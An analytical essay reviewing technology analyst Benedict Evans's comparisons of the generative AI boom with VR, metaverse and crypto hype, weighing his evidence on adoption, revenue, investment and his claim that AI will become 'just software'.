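# Benedict Evans's comparisons of the AI boom with crypto, VR and metaverse hype

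## Evans's record on VR, the metaverse and crypto

Benedict Evans is an independent technology analyst who publishes essays, a weekly newsletter and long slide presentations on where the technology industry is going. Since 2023 he has mainly covered generative AI, systems that produce text, images or code from a prompt, which he considers the biggest thing since the iPhone. Before that, he spent years covering other technologies that were candidates for that position. Virtual reality (VR) replaces what the user sees, while augmented reality (AR) adds digital objects to the user's view of the real world. The metaverse is a loose name for an internet built around the two. Crypto covers the money, assets and software that run on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers keep jointly with nobody in charge. Excitement about all of these peaked around 2021 and then faded, and sceptics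 of the AI boom expect it to fade too. Evans followed the earlier cycles closely and thinks AI is different, so his record on them gives some idea of how far to trust his judgement now.

### Career and method

Evans read history at university and became an equity analyst during the dot-com bubble. He then held strategy jobs in media and telecoms and worked at a London consultancy. From the start of 2014 to the end of 2019 he worked at Andreessen Horowitz, a large Silicon Valley venture capital firm, and in 2020 he returned to London to work for himself. He gave this account, and explained how he works, in a February 2022 interview for the McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on tech and the unpredictability of prediction with Benedict Evans*.

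Evans starts from the platform shift, a change in the technology around which the whole industry builds. Mainframes gave way to PCs, PCs to the web and the web to smartphones, at intervals of about 15 years. By December 2023, in *AI, and everything else*, he put the interval at 10 to 15 years and counted generative AI as the fifth platform. He compares studying these shifts to studying fruit flies instead of elephants, because the generations pass quickly enough for an analyst to ask what happened last time and the time before that.

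Evans is also wary of historical analogies. He told McKinsey that the Bolsheviks had learned from earlier revolutions to fear a successful general who might become another Bonaparte, so they watched Trotsky and ignored Stalin. When the iPhone appeared, many people wrongly concluded from the Mac's loss to Windows that Apple would lose again. There can be several plausible precedents, and knowing the history isn't enough to choose between them. For VR, the candidates were the smartphone and the games console.

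### VR and the games console

Evans was already comparing VR to games consoles in April 2016. He wrote in *The VR idea maze* that anyone who saw a current console thirty years early would have felt certain it was part of the future, but could not have known that this meant 50 to 100 million units rather than a billion.

Evans developed this into a full argument in *The VR winter* in May 2020. He thought the hardware had come perhaps three quarters of the way to a really good mass-market device since 2012, when people noticed that smartphone components could make VR work. Developers had spent five years trying every sort of content, but only games had really caught on. The pandemic then kept people at home, which should have helped VR, but video calls became a huge consumer habit and VR did not.

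VR's supporters usually replied that it needed time, since PCs, aircraft and the iPhone all looked feeble at first. Evans thought this misread the precedents, because in each case people knew what to build next. The original iPhone took poor photographs, ran no outside apps and lacked 3G, but Apple could clearly fix each of these within a few years. Blériot flew across the Channel six years after the Wright brothers' first powered flight. People knew how to build a lighter VR headset, but nobody could describe how VR would get from games to some other use that ordinary people would want. Evans compared the believers to the Marxists whom Karl Popper criticised, who explained every failed prediction by saying that the historical circumstances weren't right yet.

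The history of game consoles shows why better headsets might not make VR what Evans calls a universal device, one that nearly everybody uses. Consoles have improved enormously over about 40 years of Moore's Law, the steady growth in the computing power that a chip provides. Yet the number in use had gone flat at about 175 million by October 2022, when Evans returned to the point in *Ways to think about a metaverse*. Moore's Law also took the mobile phone from a four-line screen to the iPhone, and about five billion people have a smartphone, so it can't explain the difference between the two products. Evans attributes the difference to the kind of appeal each has. A smartphone's is broad, a console's is "deep and narrow", and VR's is deeper and narrower still. A console can be a very good business without being universal, but he concluded that VR will end up as a subset of that business unless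 someone finds a broader use for it.

Evans's console figure was 150 to 200 million in 2020 and 300 to 400 million in 2024, after he added gaming PCs. Even the top of that range is only 8% of five billion, so the change barely affects his argument. His choice of precedent matters more. Consoles improved for decades and stayed niche, which is enough to show that improvement doesn't guarantee universal adoption, but it doesn't show that VR is the same kind of product. Evans himself gave a competing precedent in *A month of the Vision Pro* in March 2024, where he recalled that the original Macintosh cost over $7,200 in today's money and that most people had no idea why they would need one. A decade later the world still had only 20 to 30 million consumer PCs, and then the web gave people a reason to buy. An analyst who compared home computers with consoles in 1990 would probably have expected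 them to stay niche too.

Evans also doubted that computing was moving towards greater immersion, which VR enthusiasts often argued meant that a sufficiently immersive headset must win in the end. In the October 2022 essay he suggested that computing has moved the other way, from typed commands to windows and icons, and then to a phone that people pick up and put down all day, with each step more casual than the last. "Do we really want to climb into a computer?" he asked. He added that most work, such as text and email, isn't three-dimensional, and that demonstrations of surgeons examining a 3D heart are little evidence of what other people need. He granted that someone in 1982 might have dismissed colour screens in the same way.

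Apple's Vision Pro, a $3,500 headset that went on sale in early 2024, came close to testing whether better technology would give VR headsets a clear purpose. Believers in earlier headsets could always ask critics to imagine a better version. The Vision Pro had a display good enough for reading text and apps that seemed to hang in the room, but by Evans's summary, reviewers found it amazing and couldn't say what it was for. He was firmer about the size of the market. Neither Apple nor Meta, the owner of Facebook and the largest investor in VR, expected anyone to wear a headset all day, so he concluded that it could not replace the phone and would at best be an accessory like the iPad, with about 300 million in use.

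By July 2024 Evans also had usage figures. In *The VR winter continues*, he compared the $50 billion or more that Meta had spent on VR and AR with the results of a British survey by Deloitte. The number of headsets in use was basically flat, and only a fifth of owners used theirs every day. That was about 2% of people, while perhaps 16% used a games console daily. VR still lacked product-market fit, meaning it didn't meet a need well enough for people to keep using it and paying for it. A year earlier, in *Vision Pro*, Evans had estimated that around 10 million headsets were sold in 2022, apparently with a very high rate of abandonment, so usage is a better measure of VR's success than sales, which would overstate it.

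Birchtree's *VR is hovering*, a blog reply from the same month, objected to Evans's use of smartphones as the standard. It argued that smartphones have given people unrealistic ideas of what a "massive" product is, when the current consoles have sold 230 million units combined. The objection is fair if the question is whether VR deserves to exist. But Evans was asking whether VR would succeed the smartphone, which was Mark Zuckerberg's stated reason for spending the money, and a universal device is the right standard for that question.

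### The metaverse

When Facebook renamed itself Meta in autumn 2021, Evans wrote in *Metabrand* that he thought the real rebranding was of VR, by then a stale term, as "metaverse". He called the new word "more mood-board than product".

A year later companies were asking their staff for a metaverse strategy, and Evans tried to work out what they might mean. On the narrow definition, some mix of VR and AR becomes the next universal device and the main computer for billions of people. Evans found this thesis, which was Meta's own, coherent. The metaverse would then be like the mobile internet, which was the same internet on a new screen, and its success would depend on whether people adopted headsets, a question he had already raised. To test for muddled talk, he suggested replacing "the metaverse" with "mobile" and seeing whether a question such as "does France need its own metaverse?" still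 makes sense.

The broad definition of the metaverse is a whole new internet. People would see it in 3D, much of it laid over the street through glasses. Games would take up more of daily life, and people could take clothes or characters they bought in one virtual world into the next. Evans's objection to this definition was that people were already explaining in detail how it would all work, when none of it would exist for five to ten years. He noted that it isn't obvious what it would mean to bring a tank into a chess game, but he thought the larger problem was that nobody can predict that sort of thing.

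His precedent was the "information superhighway" of the early 1990s. Evans asked readers to imagine someone in 1992 who has realised that many more people will own a PC within a decade, and that networks will connect them all. This person writes terms like multimedia, interactive TV and fibre optics on a whiteboard, draws a box round them, gives it a name, and assumes that AT&T, Disney and the New York Times Company will build it. Most of what was on the board did arrive, but in a different form and from other companies, because the internet let anyone launch a service without asking permission. The same happened with mobile. In 2002 many people expected the mobile internet to be big, but only a crazy person would have said that Apple and Google would build its platforms while Nokia and Microsoft dropped out.

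This is a good argument against blueprints, but if nobody can know, Evans can't be wrong. In the same essay, he tells the reader to check back in a decade on whether VR and AR will break out. He took a greater risk of being wrong in *Metabrand*, where he came close to making a forecast about Meta. He wrote that companies which dominate one generation of technology usually fail to seize the next, and that the future "very rarely comes from a centralised, $10bn project".

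He has since made the same complaint about the word "AI". In The Network State Podcast's *Benedict Evans on decades of disruption* (2025), he said it has become almost like "metaverse", in that a listener can't be sure what the speaker means by it.

### Crypto before and after the crash

Despite his views on VR, Evans did not dismiss crypto. In January 2022, near the top of the market, he wrote in *Tech questions for 2022* that crypto contained ideas which "could in principle be as central to tech as machine learning or open source", and that everything beyond that was a question. The religious hype for crypto annoyed him as much as the straw-man attacks on it.

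He described the history of crypto to McKinsey in three stages. The first was about money. If people agree that a bitcoin is worth something, they can pass it around on a public ledger without trusting a bank or any other third party. In the second stage, developers put small programs on the ledger. Because no one can alter these programs without permission, they work as self-executing contracts, so a loan can repay itself without relying on the borrower's good faith. Lending and trading this way became known as decentralised finance, or DeFi. In the third stage, people asked why the programs had to be about money at all. Developers could build Instagram or Spotify this way, and users would own the service and keep the profits that now go to shareholders. Promoters called this web3, counting as the first web the one where companies wrote the pages, and as the second the one from the mid-2000s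 where users wrote them but companies kept control.

This time he compared crypto with open source, software whose code anyone may read and change. In the 1990s it too had messianic followers, who expected to destroy Microsoft and end the sale of software. The ideology faded and Microsoft Office is still a huge business, but the whole technology industry now runs on open source. Most of that software runs inside companies such as Google, where outsiders can't see what the code is doing. Blockchains would change that, because their code stays visible while it runs. Evans (2022), in *Three Steps to the Future*, labelled this "Web3 = Open Source 2".

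Evans's comparison of crypto to open source is more favourable than his comparison of VR to games consoles, because open source succeeded. It also led him to the puzzle he found hardest. Crypto in 2022 was too technical for ordinary people, and the way to fix that is to hide the technology behind a simple app, but whoever runs the app is in control. In an undated thread preserved by Upcarta, he wrote, "If you fix crypto it's not crypto any more". He told McKinsey that developers could make everything work smoothly by moving it into their own data centre, but then they would have reinvented SAP, the German maker of corporate software. He didn't treat this as a refutation of crypto. The web is radically decentralised but has centralised search and social networks built on top of it, so the useful question may be which layers stay open. He was surer that consumers would never choose a product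 because it was built on a blockchain, just as they don't buy an iPhone for the open-source code inside it.

When his interviewer asked for the most overhyped trend in technology, he named web3, and then said that it might be underhyped too.

In September 2022 Evans told an audience in Germany that DeFi had collapsed over the previous six months, according to NEXT Conference's *Liveblog* (2022). The crypto exchange FTX failed that November. Web3's backers had raised tens of billions of dollars, and Axios' *Web3 is in FTX's blast radius* (2022) predicted that they would find it much harder to win public confidence.

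Evans's view of crypto and VR barely changed in 2023. In *The New Gatekeepers* (2023), he acknowledged that DeFi had "imploded" but still asked whether anyone could build financial applications on a blockchain, and whether anyone could build consumer applications there at scale. He wrote that nothing in the past 12 months had settled either question, and said the same about VR. That was too generous to crypto. The crash in prices was little evidence about whether blockchains can run software, but it was some evidence about why people had been using them. In a presentation a year earlier, Evans had cited $60 to $70 billion in DeFi applications as a possible sign of traction and asked whether speculation counts as validation. The crash was some evidence that it does not.

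In a later Farnam Street interview titled *Benedict Evans*, he called himself a centrist on both crypto and AI, and joked that this was his controversial opinion. The label fits what he had written about crypto all along, which placed him between people who thought the whole field was a Ponzi scheme and people who expected it to abolish governments.

### His former employer's investments

Andreessen Horowitz, where Evans worked, had invested in these fields, which raises the question of whether he was soft on them. He disclosed its stake in one AR company, Magic Leap, in both the 2016 essay and a more hopeful one from April 2017, *The first decade of augmented reality*. In the later essay he wrote that the industry had no mass-market AR product yet, "but we're close", and that AR was not far from its first-iPhone stage. This is his clearest forecasting error, since seven years later he wrote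 that nobody knew when the optics for AR glasses would be ready. The error favoured a company his employer had backed, although he had formed his doubts about VR while working for the same firm.

Crypto is a different case because Evans did his main writing on it after he left the firm, which went on to become one of the field's loudest promoters. Molly White, a critic of the industry, accused the firm of manipulating facts in its "State of Crypto 2023" report to draw small investors back in. Evans's own tone was much cooler, and in January 2022 he listed the firm's $20 billion in assets and 300 staff among the signs of a market awash with money. He has stayed involved in venture capital. Analyse Asia's *The New Gatekeepers & Evolution of AI & Web3 with Benedict Evans* introduced him as a venture partner at two investment firms. These ties don't seem to have made him much less critical of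 VR. Campaign Asia reported that he made the console argument on stage at an event hosted by Meta.

### VR and crypto in 2026

*VR Disrupts*, a 2026 blog post by a writer who still believes in the technology, describes Meta's VR project as "pretty much dead" and says that most of the current VR market seems dead too. On that evidence, Evans was right about headsets and right to doubt that an incumbent could create the next platform by spending heavily, but his 2017 optimism about AR was at least premature. His record on crypto is harder to judge, because he mainly said that it could matter. In February 2022, however, he thought the tools for building finished, everyday software on blockchains were about five years away, which would be early 2027.

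## Why he rated generative AI above the earlier cycles

Evans gave his reasons for rating generative AI above VR and crypto across several years of essays, slides and talks. He asks much the same questions of each technology: whether it works yet, what people must buy to try it, what they would use it for, whether the industry has moved to it, and whether anyone pays for it. He draws some of the contrasts himself, but readers have to infer others from his separate judgements of each technology.

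Evans did not at first rate generative AI as far above the earlier cycles as he later did. His December 2023 deck counted it as the fifth platform but also listed it beside crypto and the metaverse under "Ideas for 2030". By the time of his Farnam Street interview, he was clear that AI was the biggest thing since the iPhone, but only since the iPhone.

### A product that worked, with nothing to buy

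ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, released in late 2022, runs on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. People could get a usable draft or a piece of code from it on the first day. AR glasses still lacked the right optics, and web3 still lacked tools that Evans thought were years away. He made these judgements separately, so the contrast between them is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

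Evans was more guarded about how well LLMs worked. One of his 2023 slides showed an economics paper that a chatbot had invented, with a famous author, a suitable journal and the usual number of co-authors, because the model had predicted what an answer would probably look like. At that stage LLMs worked best where somebody could check the result or where a mistake did little harm. In a later essay that Willison (2025) quoted, Evans argued that new platforms are often bad at the old platform's job and succeed by doing "something else", though he still wasn't sure what that was for generative AI.

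Evans was more definite about how easy generative AI was to try. His July 2024 essay *The AI summer* compared the 5.4 million iPhones Apple sold in the first 12 months with the 100 million users ChatGPT reached in two months. ChatGPT was just a website and could use everything the industry had built over 25 years, so OpenAI didn't have to wait for anyone to buy a device or build a network. Evans therefore didn't take the difference as proof that people wanted ChatGPT more.

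Free access also makes a product easy to abandon. As Evans noted, someone who has paid $650 for a smartphone has already decided that it's useful, which isn't true of someone who has spent five minutes on a website. By that reasoning, abandoned headsets count more heavily against VR than lapsed users do against ChatGPT. This argument does little to distinguish AI from crypto, though, because people could buy a token on the phone they already had.

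### Coding as the first clear use

In 2023, Evans put code assistants first among generative AI's early wins, and by 2026 coding was the only use he was sure had found product-market fit. His May 2026 deck, *AI eats the world* (Evans, 2026), charted companies' spending on AI for eight purposes, at the annual rate as of March 2026. Coding came first, followed by legal work and customer support, and he captioned the chart "ChatGPT, make me a chart of product-market fit". The figures came from Andreessen Horowitz, his former employer and a large investor in AI. They probably cover only part of the market, since the chart's scale stops at $4 billion a year and the leading AI companies were by then taking in billions a month.

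In a June 2026 talk in Singapore, transcribed in *SuperAI 2026* (2026), he attributed the surge to agentic coding, in which software agents write code with much less supervision than earlier assistants needed. Uber had used up its AI budget for the whole year in the first quarter. This is hard to square with the view of Ed Zitron, a prominent critic quoted that July in International Business Times UK's *'GenAI Doesn't Work'* (2026). Companies do waste money on software, but they don't usually overrun a budget on a tool their programmers have no use for.

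Yet Evans told the same audience that coding is "actually a pretty small market" and compared AI with VisiCalc, the first successful spreadsheet. An Apple II set up to run it cost $12,000 or $13,000 in today's money and did a week of an accountant's work in half an hour, so an accountant had to have one. A lawyer would have thought it very cool but had little use for it, because lawyers don't make spreadsheets all day. Evans thinks most people who look at ChatGPT are in the lawyer's position.

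This sounds like his case against VR, where only games had caught on. He doesn't discuss the resemblance, but the cases differ in two ways. Companies were already paying for AI in seven other fields on his chart, though they paid much less. And programmers use AI to make software for other people, so its effects can spread well beyond programmers, whereas a better VR game mostly benefits its players.

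### Founders, investors and promoters

Evans began the December 2023 deck with charts of what the tech industry had been paying attention to. One showed the share of front-page articles on Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers, that were about the iPhone, AI or crypto between 2007 and 2023. In the caption, he wrote that AI had "taken over the tech industry hype cycle". Ben Werdmuller (2023), who linked to the deck on his blog, found the comparison helpful because it showed how different the hype for AI was from the hype for crypto.

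The next chart showed the number of start-ups in each batch at Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley programme for new companies, split into AI and everything else. Evans called the result a "startup surge" and asked what was wrong with any founder who wasn't working on generative AI. A third chart showed venture investment in American software companies slowing, except in AI.

These charts are weaker evidence than the spending on coding. The first measures excitement, as Evans acknowledges in his caption, and people were excited about crypto too. The Y Combinator chart has no separate line for crypto, so it can't show whether web3 ever attracted founders on the same scale. The argument is also somewhat circular, because Evans partly defines a platform shift by this kind of movement. His May 2026 deck describes all innovation, investment and company creation switching to the new thing, but founders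 and investors can all make that switch and still be wrong.

Sceptics have made this point more sharply, saying that the same people promoted both web3 and generative AI. Ben Waber, chief executive of the workplace analytics company Humanyze, told Christopher Mims of the Wall Street Journal that the people talking about generative AI had until recently been talking about web3. "The Venn diagram is a circle," he said in *Artificial Intelligence Supplants Crypto, Web3, and the Metaverse*. A blogger who linked to the article replied that anyone can imagine using generative AI, while almost nobody had cared about meetings in virtual reality.

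Evans largely accepts the charge. In his newsletter of 31 August 2025, he wrote that crypto's "con-artists have moved on (mostly to AI)", while people working on financial infrastructure were quietly building things with blockchains (Evans, 2025). Promoters follow money and attention, so their arrival shows little beyond where those have gone. It is a good reason to ignore their forecasts and give less weight to the number of start-ups, but it doesn't show whether programmers find coding agents useful.

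### Revenue

In December 2023 Evans put OpenAI's revenue at $1.3 billion. By May 2026 he was charting monthly revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic on a scale that went up to $4 billion, and he called the growth unprecedented. In his notes to the chart, he explained that the companies report "annualised" revenue, which is the last four weeks' sales multiplied by 13. He also labelled OpenAI's figures as net and Anthropic's as gross, so the two aren't directly comparable.

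In September 2026 a figure of $70 billion a year for OpenAI's revenue circulated widely. Axios then reported in October that this figure included sales through partners in full, as Anthropic's figures do, and was $20 billion too high on the earlier basis. Fortune reported in December that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly changed in two months, although OpenAI says revenue is growing rapidly. Even if growth has stalled, revenue is almost 40 times what Evans reported three years earlier.

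VR never came close to this. According to the same 2023 deck, Meta had put $16 billion into VR and AR over the previous 12 months, for sales of less than $1 billion a quarter. Crypto is a harder comparison because it also attracted a great deal of money, but many people bought tokens hoping to sell them for more. A company that subscribes to a coding agent has nothing to resell, so it has little reason to keep paying once the agent stops being useful. Evans doesn't make this argument, though it fits his earlier question about whether speculation in crypto counted as validation.

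### Wide but shallow use

Evans mainly doubted how many people would ever care about VR, and he has asked almost the same question about chatbots. By July 2024, between a quarter and a third of people in the developed world had tried one. He wrote in *The AI summer* that most of them had played with it once or twice or went back only every couple of weeks, and that surveys showed little growth in active users over the previous nine to 12 months.

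Evans argued that an LLM looks like a product but isn't one. The web and the iPhone both went through a slow, painful period in which companies found out what people wanted from them. Apple hadn't planned the App Store when it launched the iPhone. ChatGPT skipped that stage because the research itself produced a chatbot, and a chatbot looks finished. Users type something in and "get magic back", but the answer may be wrong, or not useful to them in that form. Evans thought Microsoft had mistaken an LLM for a finished product when it rushed to add a chatbot to its search engine, Bing.

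Evans returned to the problem in May 2025 in *GenAI's adoption puzzle*. He estimated that about 30% of people had taken up chatbots in two years, but that only 5% to 15% used one every day, while at least twice as many used one weekly. He saw two possible explanations and didn't choose between them. People might just need more time to change their habits, or the product might still be wrong, as mobile internet products were before the iPhone.

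Those daily figures, compared with the British survey he had used against VR, suggest that after two and a half years chatbots were far more widely used than headsets but still no more of a daily habit than games consoles, though the surveys differ in place and method. Consoles, however, had taken decades to reach that level.

AI companies publish little about daily use. In his August 2025 newsletter, Evans complained that OpenAI reported weekly users, 700 million at the time, when somebody who can think of a reason to use ChatGPT only once or twice a week is "not really a user at all". Google and Microsoft had begun to report tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. He compared this to YouTube reporting how many bits it had sent, which could double because of sharper video without adding viewers. In *AI's metrics question* he blamed some of the confusion on poor data and definitions,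 but more of it on uncertainty about what generative AI will become.

Evans's readers are not representative of the general public. When he polled them in September 2025, 79% used AI every day, according to the asset manager Robeco, compared with 10% to 15% of chatbot users in general.

By February 2026 Evans had a better measure of usage, drawn from the summaries of 2025 activity that OpenAI had sent its users. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, he worked out from the figures people shared that 80% of users had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in the year, or under three a day. Only about 5% paid. He called this usage "a mile wide but an inch deep", and repeated the phrase and the figures in the May deck. Of 900 million weekly users, 5% is about 45 million people.

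The message count doesn't prove quite as much as Evans thought. He supposed that the same 80% used ChatGPT a couple of times a week at most, but someone who asks it two questions a day sends only 730 messages a year. Message counts also become a worse measure of use as agents spread, because a request that starts hours of work counts the same as a request for a recipe. The fact that only 5% pay is stronger evidence of shallow use, though people also use search engines heavily without paying.

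In his June 2026 talk, Evans suggested that OpenAI had stopped updating its user count out of embarrassment. In September, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, a third more than the figure in his deck. Evans was wrong if he thought growth had stopped, but a weekly total doesn't establish how often people use ChatGPT. Alphabet's October figure for its Gemini app, more than 1 billion users, was monthly, which is an even weaker measure by Evans's standard.

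Personal agents, which can browse, send email and buy things for their owners, might turn occasional users into daily ones. CNA reported in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's agent, within a month and a half. That is quick, but it counts people who tried the agent without any commitment, and the same kind of count misled the industry about ChatGPT in 2023. Evans's finding still looks right for most consumers but out of date for programmers.

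### A real technology and a possible bubble

Evans can think that the technology is real and also that the investment may be a bubble, because people could find AI useful even if the companies paying for data centres can't charge enough to get their money back.

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta spent about $400 billion on capital expenditure (capex) in 2025, mostly on data centres and chips. By February they planned to spend at least $650 billion in 2026, and by May about $700 billion. Evans compared that with roughly $300 billion a year for the world's telecoms companies and $1 trillion for oil and gas. Meta's total spending on VR and AR up to mid-2024 would cover about four weeks of the four companies' planned 2026 capex. He told the Singapore audience that capex was approaching or passing half of revenue at Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet, and that Alphabet had just raised $85 billion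 in equity.

The companies see their AI spending as insurance. In *AI eats the world*, Evans (2024) described it as an asymmetric bet, in which spending too much might do less harm than losing the next platform. The bet may well be sensible, but Meta could have defended its VR spending the same way, so the size of the investment is weak evidence of the technology's quality.

Evans compares LLMs in 2026 with mobile networks in 2010 to show how the bet could go wrong. Phone companies had sold unlimited data at a flat rate, assuming people would use little. Then the iPhone got 3G, people began to watch video, and the networks struggled until the companies changed their prices. The AI labs had a similar problem in the spring of 2026, when coding agents used far more computing power than the labs' subscriptions allowed for.

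More worrying for investors is that the phone companies' shares stayed flat over the following 10 or 15 years, even as mobile data traffic grew by 1,500 to 2,000 times. Their networks were all much alike, so most of the profit from the mobile internet went to the businesses that built services on top of them. Evans thinks AI models are also much alike and lack network effects, which protect a leader by making its product more valuable as more people use it. While computing power is scarce, the labs can charge according to what their models are worth to a customer. He doubts that this will last, because models become 50 to 100 times more efficient to run each year and new capacity is on the way.

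Mobile networks earned poor returns for years, but they didn't collapse, and people used the capacity they built. The comparison therefore suggests poor returns for AI rather than a crash. The AI labs' valuations are a better reason to fear a crash. By Evans's figures, investors valued OpenAI and Anthropic each at more than the combined value at flotation, adjusted for inflation, of all the American venture-backed companies that went public between 1995 and 2000.

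In *The AI summer* he had also offered a more optimistic reading, which he admitted was a little Panglossian. He argued that a bubble would really be driven by the belief that LLMs can do everything by themselves. Hundreds of start-ups building products on top of LLMs are betting that this belief is false, so he called them "the anti-bubble". Their bet doesn't protect whoever paid for the data centres from losses, however.

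Some of the largest plans had already shrunk by early 2026. OpenAI had spoken of $1.4 trillion in undated commitments, but Evans (2026) reported in his 22 February newsletter that it was now telling investors $600 billion by 2030. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, had replaced a promised $100 billion investment in OpenAI with one of $30 billion. In November, after a day of falling share prices, Siegler (2026) expected more turbulence while investors worked out what a political shake-up would mean for data centres (*Inklings #032*). The Next Web reported that month that OpenAI had taken in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion.

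## The claim that a technology becomes "just software" once it works

Evans expects generative AI to outlast any bubble and then to stop seeming remarkable. He told Shane Parrish in the Farnam Street interview that in ten years' time "it'll just be software". The phrase comes from an old joke about AI. Evans uses it both to make a point about words and to forecast what AI will do to the economy. The point about words is much easier to support.

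### From Tesler's remark to Evans's forecast

The joke goes back to Larry Tesler, a computer scientist who later worked on text editing at Xerox PARC. Evans's slides quote him as saying in 1970 that "AI is whatever machines can't do yet". In his *CV*, Tesler dates the remark to about 1970 and complains that people misquote it. He says his actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

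Tesler was describing people who define humanity partly by its intelligence and so conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do isn't intelligence. His point was about human pride, and it doesn't settle how much the machine has achieved. Evans instead uses the joke to describe how an impressive technology loses its grand name once it works and people get used to it.

Evans told the joke in that form near the start of *Ways to think about AGI*, an essay from May 2024. Calculators have superhuman arithmetic and databases have superhuman memory, but neither can do anything else, and people call both software. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means software with intelligence meaningfully equivalent to a person's. Every few decades researchers have thought they were close to it, but Evans wrote that each attempt produced more software "(or just didn't work)". He suspected that,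 as with "AI", people would call some future version of ChatGPT just software and need a new term to replace "AGI" for whatever was still missing.

Earlier that year he had given everyday examples to Contagious, a marketing magazine. In the 1970s and early 1980s people thought of databases as a sort of artificial intelligence, a view he sees in the film *Tron*. Companies now use databases to handle expenses, and employees filing claims don't call the system AI. Phones use AI to focus every photograph, but their owners think of it as a camera. He said generative AI would by default look like that in ten years, "Unless, of course, it goes to AGI and kills us all".

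In his May 2025 deck, Evans laid the joke out as a timeline. Databases were "Super-human memory!" in 1975 and software in 2025. Machine learning, in which computers learn patterns from examples, was "AI!" in 2015 and software ten years later. LLMs were "AI! Super-Intelligence!" in 2025, and for 2035 he wrote "software?". He made the same prediction to Parrish without the question mark. The next slide in the deck begins "Yes, but…", and a few slides later he allows that the change could be a lot bigger than a platform shift if the models keep improving.

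### Three claims in one phrase

"Just software" can mean that people will stop calling LLMs AI once the technology is familiar. It can also mean that companies will build LLMs into so many ordinary products and tasks that nobody keeps track of them, much as nobody now could say how many databases their employer has. A third meaning is that LLMs will have no larger effects than earlier platform shifts. Evans made all three claims without distinguishing them in his answer to Parrish, where he said that the impact on employment, productivity and the wider economy would be much like that of the other shifts.

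Knowing that a technology has been renamed and built into ordinary products tells us little about how large its effects are. ACM Ubiquity's *The Elevator* (2018) describes elevators as one of the "extraordinary ordinary things" that people use without noticing that they were once revolutionary. Yet Nichols, writing as an employee of the manufacturer Otis, credits them in *The Evolution of Elevators* with making possible the tall buildings that define modern cities. Whole occupations can also disappear with little notice. The Computer History Museum's *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs* lists laundresses, telephone operators and the secretarial pool among the workers whose absence only the oldest people notice.

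Evans's May 2026 deck shows that American supermarkets came to stock about five times as many products once barcodes, which arrived in 1974, let them automate their inventories. Shoppers don't notice the stock database, let alone think of it as AI. The web, another of his examples, is just as ordinary now, but it removed the costs of printing, shops and cables that had protected newspapers, retailers and television companies from competition. So even if the effects of AI are no larger than those of earlier platform shifts, they could still ruin a particular company or industry.

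The timeline also has only two completed cases, and Evans's description of databases and calculators suggests why they may be poor guides. He said they can do one superhuman thing and nothing else. LLMs can do many things, which is why people find them exciting. In the May 2026 deck he contrasts old software, which automated what somebody could describe in logical steps, with AI, which can automate anything that has enough training data or whose results people can check at scale. That is a much larger set of tasks, so it isn't safe to infer the size of AI's effects from those of databases.

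### The elevator attendant and the accountant

Evans's clearest example of a job that disappeared is the elevator attendant. He charts the number of American attendants between 1900 and 1990 and writes that "this entire job became a button". Henn (2015), in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, recalls that attendants used to guide the car to a level stop and people were wary of elevators without them. Otis launched an automatic elevator, the Autotronic, in 1950.

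He presents this as the less common outcome, and some evidence suggests it is rare. Quartz's *Over the last 60 years, automation has totally eliminated just one US occupation* reported on a working paper by James Bessen, a Harvard economist, who examined the 270 occupations in the 1950 census and found that automation had since eliminated only one, the elevator operator. The count is narrow, though, because Bessen attributes the loss of telegraph operators to obsolescence instead of automation, and an occupation that lost nine-tenths of its workers would still count as surviving.

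Evans uses accountants as his example of the more common outcome, charting their share of American employment under the heading "More often, the job changes". In Stratechery's *An Interview with Benedict Evans About AI and Software* (2026), he told Ben Thompson about a woman who had just retired from one of the big four accounting firms. She had started in the 1980s by checking whether a large company's subsidiaries agreed about what they had paid one another. For a group with 75 legal entities, the auditors laid 75 sheets of graph paper along one side of an empty meeting room and 75 down another, then spent three months filling in the floor between them. Computers do that work now, but there are more auditors than there were in the 1980s.

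The story shows that a profession can lose a huge amount of drudgery and still grow, but not that software caused the growth. Evans himself says that software is only one of the stories in a related chart, which shows how many accounting graduates American firms hired.

Evans explains the difference between the two occupations by distinguishing a task from a job. Stopping a car level with the floor was nearly all an elevator attendant did, whereas filling in graph paper was only a step towards an auditor's opinion on the accounts. This distinction is useful in hindsight but harder to apply in advance. Evans asks which case outsourcing in the Philippines will resemble, but he doesn't answer. The industry provides two million jobs and 8% of the country's GDP. Automatic elevators and accounting software are equally ordinary today, so the label "just software" fits both and can't be used to predict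 which outcome those workers face.

### What it implies for products

In May 2026, Evans offered "a provisional thesis" that if LLMs become an ordinary component, most of the profit should go to whoever builds useful things out of them. He thinks a chat box is a terrible interface for most purposes, so people will need apps, and the AI labs can't build or generate all of them. The models are much alike and have no network effects to protect them. He concludes that they will become infrastructure and that innovation will move to the products built on them.

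Evans told Thompson that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had presented the company as something like the Windows of AI, when it looked more like AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing service. A law firm doesn't care whose cloud its legal software runs on, and Evans expects it to care just as little whose model the software uses. In the May 2026 deck, he supports this with benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis, a testing company, and writes that the models are very similar for most general and consumer use. He acknowledged to Thompson that people who use them every day do see differences, with one better at code and another at images. Even if the models are interchangeable, it's unclear whether the labs will build the successful apps themselves.

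Investors were more worried about the companies that already sell apps, whose shares had been falling on fears that AI would replace their products. Thompson opened the February 2026 interview by asking whether software was dead. Evans agreed that AI had made programs ten or perhaps a hundred times quicker and cheaper to write, but he had never thought writing the code was the hard part. Somebody has to notice a problem, work out the right way to solve it, and get companies to buy the solution.

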